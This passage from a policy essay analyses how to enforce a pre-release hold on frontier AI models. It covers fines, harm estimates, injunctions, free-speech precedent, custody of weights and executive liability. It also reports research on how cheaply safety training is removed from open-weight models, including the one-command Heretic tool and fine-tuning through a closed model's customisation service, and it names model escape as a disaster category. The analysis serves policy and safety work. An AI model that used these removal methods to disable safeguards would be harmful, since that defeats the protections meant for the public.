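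If the fine runs until the developer delists the model (takes down its own download page), a developer that delists on March 22 also owes $20 million. Delisting does some good, because casual users may not look for the model elsewhere. But this rule most benefits a developer that deliberately leaves the page up just long enough for others to copy the files.

If the fine never stops, the developer owes $3.65 billion a year. For a company that discounts future payments at 10% a year, that equals paying $36.5 billion today, which is more than most developers own. A court could easily find such a fine excessive. The developer would also have no reason to help limit the damage, since nothing it did would reduce the fine.

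A fixed sum, owed in full on the day of publication, would suit open-weight releases better than any of the three rules. The law could also fine the developer daily until it completes the steps it can still take, such as delisting the model, asking other sites to remove copies and giving testers immediate access.

### Two kinds of harm

Premature publication does harm in two ways. It takes away days that defenders could have used to prepare, for example by repairing software the model can attack. It can also do lasting harm if the review would have led the authority to block the model or the developer to change it. The expected harm, H, is

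H = d × L + q × B

where:

- d is the number of days of the hold that the developer skips
- L is the harm from each lost day of preparation
- q is the chance that the review would have blocked or changed the model
- B is the lasting harm that this would have prevented

Suppose L is $2 million and q is 5%. B is $4 billion if the weights are out but only $100 million if the model is hosted, because the developer can switch off a hosted model once the testers find the problem. The table compares the expected harm with the daily fine.

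| Days early | Expected harm, hosted | Expected harm, open-weight | Fine at $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 million | $202 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $25 million | $220 million | $100 million |
| 30 | $65 million | $260 million | $300 million |

The fine exceeds the harm from a hosted launch in every row, but it exceeds the harm from published weights only if the developer publishes at least 26 days early. Most of the harm from publishing weights doesn't depend on how early they are published, so a fine based only on the number of days can't match it.

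The figures are invented. Legislators would have great difficulty estimating q and B, but they can use Becker's condition to set the fine from the developer's gain without knowing either. The formula is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. A security measure that costs $3 million per hold is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of publication ten days early by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

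B also depends on how soon someone else would publish a similar model. The $4 billion could be $500 million of harm a month for eight months, after which comparable weights would have been available anyway. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. Both figures rely on measurements from 2025 or earlier.

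If a leading closed model's weights became public, that lag would be a rough guide to how long the extra harm would last. A company that leads only the open-weight developers probably has a shorter lead over the next open-weight developer. Defenders may also have been using closed models of similar ability for months, in which case each lost day of preparation would do less harm.

### How published models spread

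For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, usually made by different people. Copies are stored in separate accounts and on separate sites, so deleting an original does not remove them.

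Removing safety training used to require some knowledge of how models work internally. In November 2025, people began using Heretic, a tool that removes safety training with a single command. The output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

These figures count pages on Hugging Face, some of which may contain the same weights, and 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the pages. Many of the models are also small enough to run on a laptop. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only well-resourced groups can run and retrain the largest open-weight models. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

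People who adapt models also have a reason to work fast. *Racing to Release* (2026) found that modified models on Hugging Face tended to get less recognition the longer their makers took to publish them. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 public derivatives when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% of downloads went to models that people had modified at least twice. An order that named only the original file would not cover these modified versions.

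### How well safeguards survive

Developers of hosted models rely partly on separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave these filters out. Safeguards trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing.

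Newer methods try to make safeguards resist retraining. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal take more resources.

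Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because a thief or customer can't reactivate knowledge that the model never had. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons, though one attempt, with gpt-oss, failed. Filtering is harder for hacking skills, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also doesn't stop a user from giving the model dangerous documents to read.

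This kind of filtering has to happen before training, so a developer can't add it during a 30-day hold. If a model fails its tests for lack of filtering, the developer may have to retrain it from the start, which makes publishing early more tempting. Testers should therefore review an open-weight developer's filtering plans before training begins. During the hold, they should test both the version the developer intends to publish and a version whose safeguards they have tried to remove, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

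### The case that the added risk is small

Many researchers argue that an open-weight release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. If criminals can download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little risk. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Models have become far more capable since then, so this finding is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

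*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on open weights miss the main weakness. Researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its developer's customisation service. This is a fair warning against assuming that hosted models are safe, but their developers can watch for customers who do this and cut off their access, which is impossible once the weights are public.

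Open weights also have benefits. Tse and colleagues point out that outside researchers can inspect a model's internal workings, defenders can adapt it and run it on their machines, and organisations can use it without sending private data to another company. Speakers of less common languages can retrain it for their needs. A 30-day hold would delay these benefits by only a month, and people would then enjoy them for years.

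The framework's backers show that a developer can support openness and still wait to release weights. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights. The framework recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses set danger lines. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

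The marginal-risk argument is a good reason to exempt models that are no more capable than ones people can already download, but a poor reason to exempt models that are much more capable. Tse and colleagues also warn that many releases that each add a little risk can together increase it a lot, so the authority should not compare each model only with the last one published.

### Emergency injunctions

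If officials learn that a developer is about to publish weights, they can ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order. In an emergency, a judge can grant one without first hearing the developer. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for up to another 14, which nearly covers a 30-day hold. A preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the developer, can last until the end of the case.

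The main weakness is timing, because a developer can upload the files to a private page days in advance and then make them public with one click. Officials would probably need a tip from an employee to stop this. Anthropic's proposals for federal law in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) include anonymous reporting channels and a ban on retaliation against staff who report concerns. For open-weight developers, the law should also make clear that employees can go directly to the authority, since an internal complaint could take longer than the upload.

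An injunction can work very well while the developer and its staff hold the only copies of the weights, but, like an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, it usually can't reach a stranger who has already downloaded them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model's release or use if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

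Under the 37-page draft bill, one federal court in Washington would hear these cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Outside evaluators would assess developers' models every 180 days. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Bill*). The draft left the penalty amounts blank or in brackets.

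The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes this language and reports two criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. He also argued that the draft would probably make models harder to block than they are under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

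Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies but also to guard against abuse of the power. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power, and said Anthropic would revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

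The government cannot take down a model once its weights are published, so it would need to act before release. The draft makes this difficult because it appears to leave the developer free to publish while the department prepares its case. The word "imminent" could also cause a problem. Someone might need months to turn a downloaded model into a weapon, so a judge could decide that the disaster was not imminent even if the weights were due out the next morning. Congress could fix this by making the test whether the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass.

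A hold would help both sides of this dispute. The developer would already have a duty to wait, so officials would have time to gather evidence and a judge would have time to hear both sides. Under another option, from Anthropic's June framework, an agency could block a model provisionally, but the decision would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work in a broadly similar way and also lack a hold.

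### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the federal government sued The Progressive, a small Wisconsin political magazine, to stop it from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design and lets the government ask a court to prevent its disclosure.

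Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would limit its freedom to publish, while a wrong ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed.

Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator that contained much of the same information, and sent copies to newspapers. The government got a restraining order against one in California, but on September 16 the Madison Press Connection, in Wisconsin, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published Morland's article in its November issue.

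The orders delayed the article by about six months, far longer than any proposed AI hold, but they failed once somebody else published the same ideas. Hansen could work out how a bomb functions from public information, but nobody can work out a model's exact weights that way, so an order against an AI developer might hold up better in that respect. A rival could still train and publish an equally dangerous model.

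### The Defense Distributed gun files

In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for 3D printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then warned the group that putting the files online might be an illegal export of weapons data. The group took them down, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

The group sued in 2015, arguing that the government was violating its right to free speech, and asked for permission to publish while the case continued. A federal appeals court refused in 2016, partly because files published in the meantime would stay online for good even if the group later lost. The group could still publish the files if it won.

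The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. The group put its files online on July 27. Four days later, a federal judge in Seattle suspended the permission at the request of several states. The group removed the files from public download and later began selling them to American customers by mail, which the order did not forbid. By then, other people had copied the files and posted them elsewhere.

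The 2013 letter and the 2018 order controlled what Defense Distributed did but did not remove the copies. The 2016 ruling achieved more for files the group had not yet released, because it kept the government's restrictions in force while those files were still private. This suggests that an AI authority should focus most of its effort on the hours before publication.

### The free-speech objection

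American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. If publishing weights counts as speech, a rule that makes developers wait for official approval looks like a prior restraint. Enforcing the rule with a fine instead of an injunction might not solve this, since the developer would still be punished for speaking before the government allowed it.

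Several courts have treated computer code as speech. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the Constitution protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

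Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) offers more support for a hold. A hacker magazine had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The program was already widely available, so the order had little effect on its spread.

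Weights are less like ordinary speech than the code in any of these cases, because a person can read source code and learn from it but can't read billions of numbers in the same way. Still, researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and publishing them lets others check a developer's claims. American courts have not settled how much protection weights should get.

Congress could reduce the legal risk by leaving the developer free to publish its research paper, training methods and opinions during the hold. The tests should cover abilities like breaking into networks and helping to make pathogens. If officials could delay a model because it was good at political persuasion, the rule would look much more like censorship.

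The length of the hold matters too. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it did not guarantee a quick decision by a judge. The Court said that within a short, fixed time, a censor must either approve a film or go to court to prove it can be banned. In 1971 the Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports after reading into it limits of 14 days to start a court case and 60 days to finish it.

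A 30-day hold that ends automatically unless officials persuade a judge to extend it would follow this pattern fairly closely. It would have a reasonable chance of surviving, especially if the government had real test results from other models of similar ability. A hold that an agency could renew indefinitely would have a much poorer chance.

### Custody of the weights

An authority could rely less on last-minute court orders if no single person or company could release the weights during the hold. S. 2938 would give the government a copy of the weights, and *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary on the bill, praises the disclosures the bill would require before deployment. But giving the government a copy would not stop the developer from publishing its own.

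Effective custody would have to cover every copy. The developer could keep the weights encrypted on locked servers and split the key with an outside custodian, so that moving the files off those servers required both to agree. Staff could still send requests to the model and work on its safeguards. When the hold ended, the custodian would have to release its part of the key unless a court ordered otherwise.

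A dishonest developer could defeat custody by keeping a secret copy. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and one from near the end may be almost as good as the final one. Inspectors would struggle to prove that they had found them all. Custody would therefore be most useful against thieves, rogue employees, and developers that had intended to comply but suddenly changed their minds. The custodian would also become a target, so its security would have to be as good as the developer's.

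### Duties on hosting sites

Meta tried to take down LLaMA only after the weights had spread. To allow earlier action, the law could require hosting sites to check with the authority before letting a known frontier developer's account make a new model public. Few companies train frontier models, so the list of accounts would be short, and sites wouldn't have to examine the hundreds of thousands of harmless models that other people upload.

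A developer determined to publish could get around the rule by using its own website, a foreign host, BitTorrent or an account under another name. The rule would mainly prevent accidental releases and remove the most convenient route to a large audience.

Hosting sites are less likely to catch modified copies. They can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but compressing or retraining a model changes the fingerprint. When *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the site had flagged only 16.5% of them under its content policy. The site had no legal duty to flag every such model, so a law might raise that figure, but it would be unwise to rely on sites to find most copies.

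### Deposits

A deposit that the developer forfeits if it publishes early works like the fixed sum described above. Leaving $200 million with the authority for 30 days would cost a developer about $1.6 million if it could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, which is a small amount for a company selling $100 million a day.

For a start-up with $30 million, the same deposit would amount to a ban. The law could let small developers buy a bond instead, under which a financial company promises to pay if the developer breaches the hold. The bond company would want to check the developer's security and finances first, which would be useful, but it might refuse to cover open-weight developers. A smaller deposit with strict custody would be fairer to them.

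A deposit makes notification more expensive, so it could also encourage developers to publish without notifying the authority. The penalty for doing so should therefore be well above the deposit.

### Certification and criminal liability

Fines fall mainly on a company's shareholders, while an executive who approves an early release may get a bonus for it. A law could require a named executive to certify, when the hold begins, that the company has listed every copy of the weights and that nobody will release them before the hold ends. Anthropic's framework proposes a milder rule, under which companies would name the officer responsible for their safety framework and certify once a year that they were following it, with civil penalties for seriously misleading statements. An annual certificate would come too late to protect a particular hold.

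In American financial law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already allows a prison sentence of up to 20 years for a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report. But proving what an executive knew is difficult. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the provision, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

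For an AI hold, the certificate would help prosecutors because an executive who had signed it could not plausibly claim to have been unaware of the hold. It would help less if an employee published the weights after a vague hint from a superior.

Congress could also make it a crime to wilfully publish a model's weights during a hold, as the FRONTIER Act would for violating an emergency order. The threat of prison could deter even a founder whose start-up can't pay a fine. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, a trial could take years, and executives abroad might never face one. Criminal liability should apply only to people who knew the hold was in force, so that an engineer doesn't risk prison over an honest mistake about whether an updated model needed a new hold.

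### Loss of government contracts

The government can exclude a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. For a developer with large federal sales, this could cost far more than a fine, and the government would have nothing to collect. Under existing rules, agencies may exclude a company only to protect the government's interests, not to punish it. Congress could avoid disputes over which purpose an exclusion serves by making a deliberate breach of a hold an express ground for exclusion.

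The threat of exclusion from federal contracts is weakest against the developers most likely to publish weights, such as Chinese companies and small start-ups, which may have no such contracts to lose. It may not be very credible against a leading American developer, because agencies that depend on its models would suffer too. Officials would be more willing to carry out the threat if it excluded the company only from new contracts and let agencies finish existing ones.
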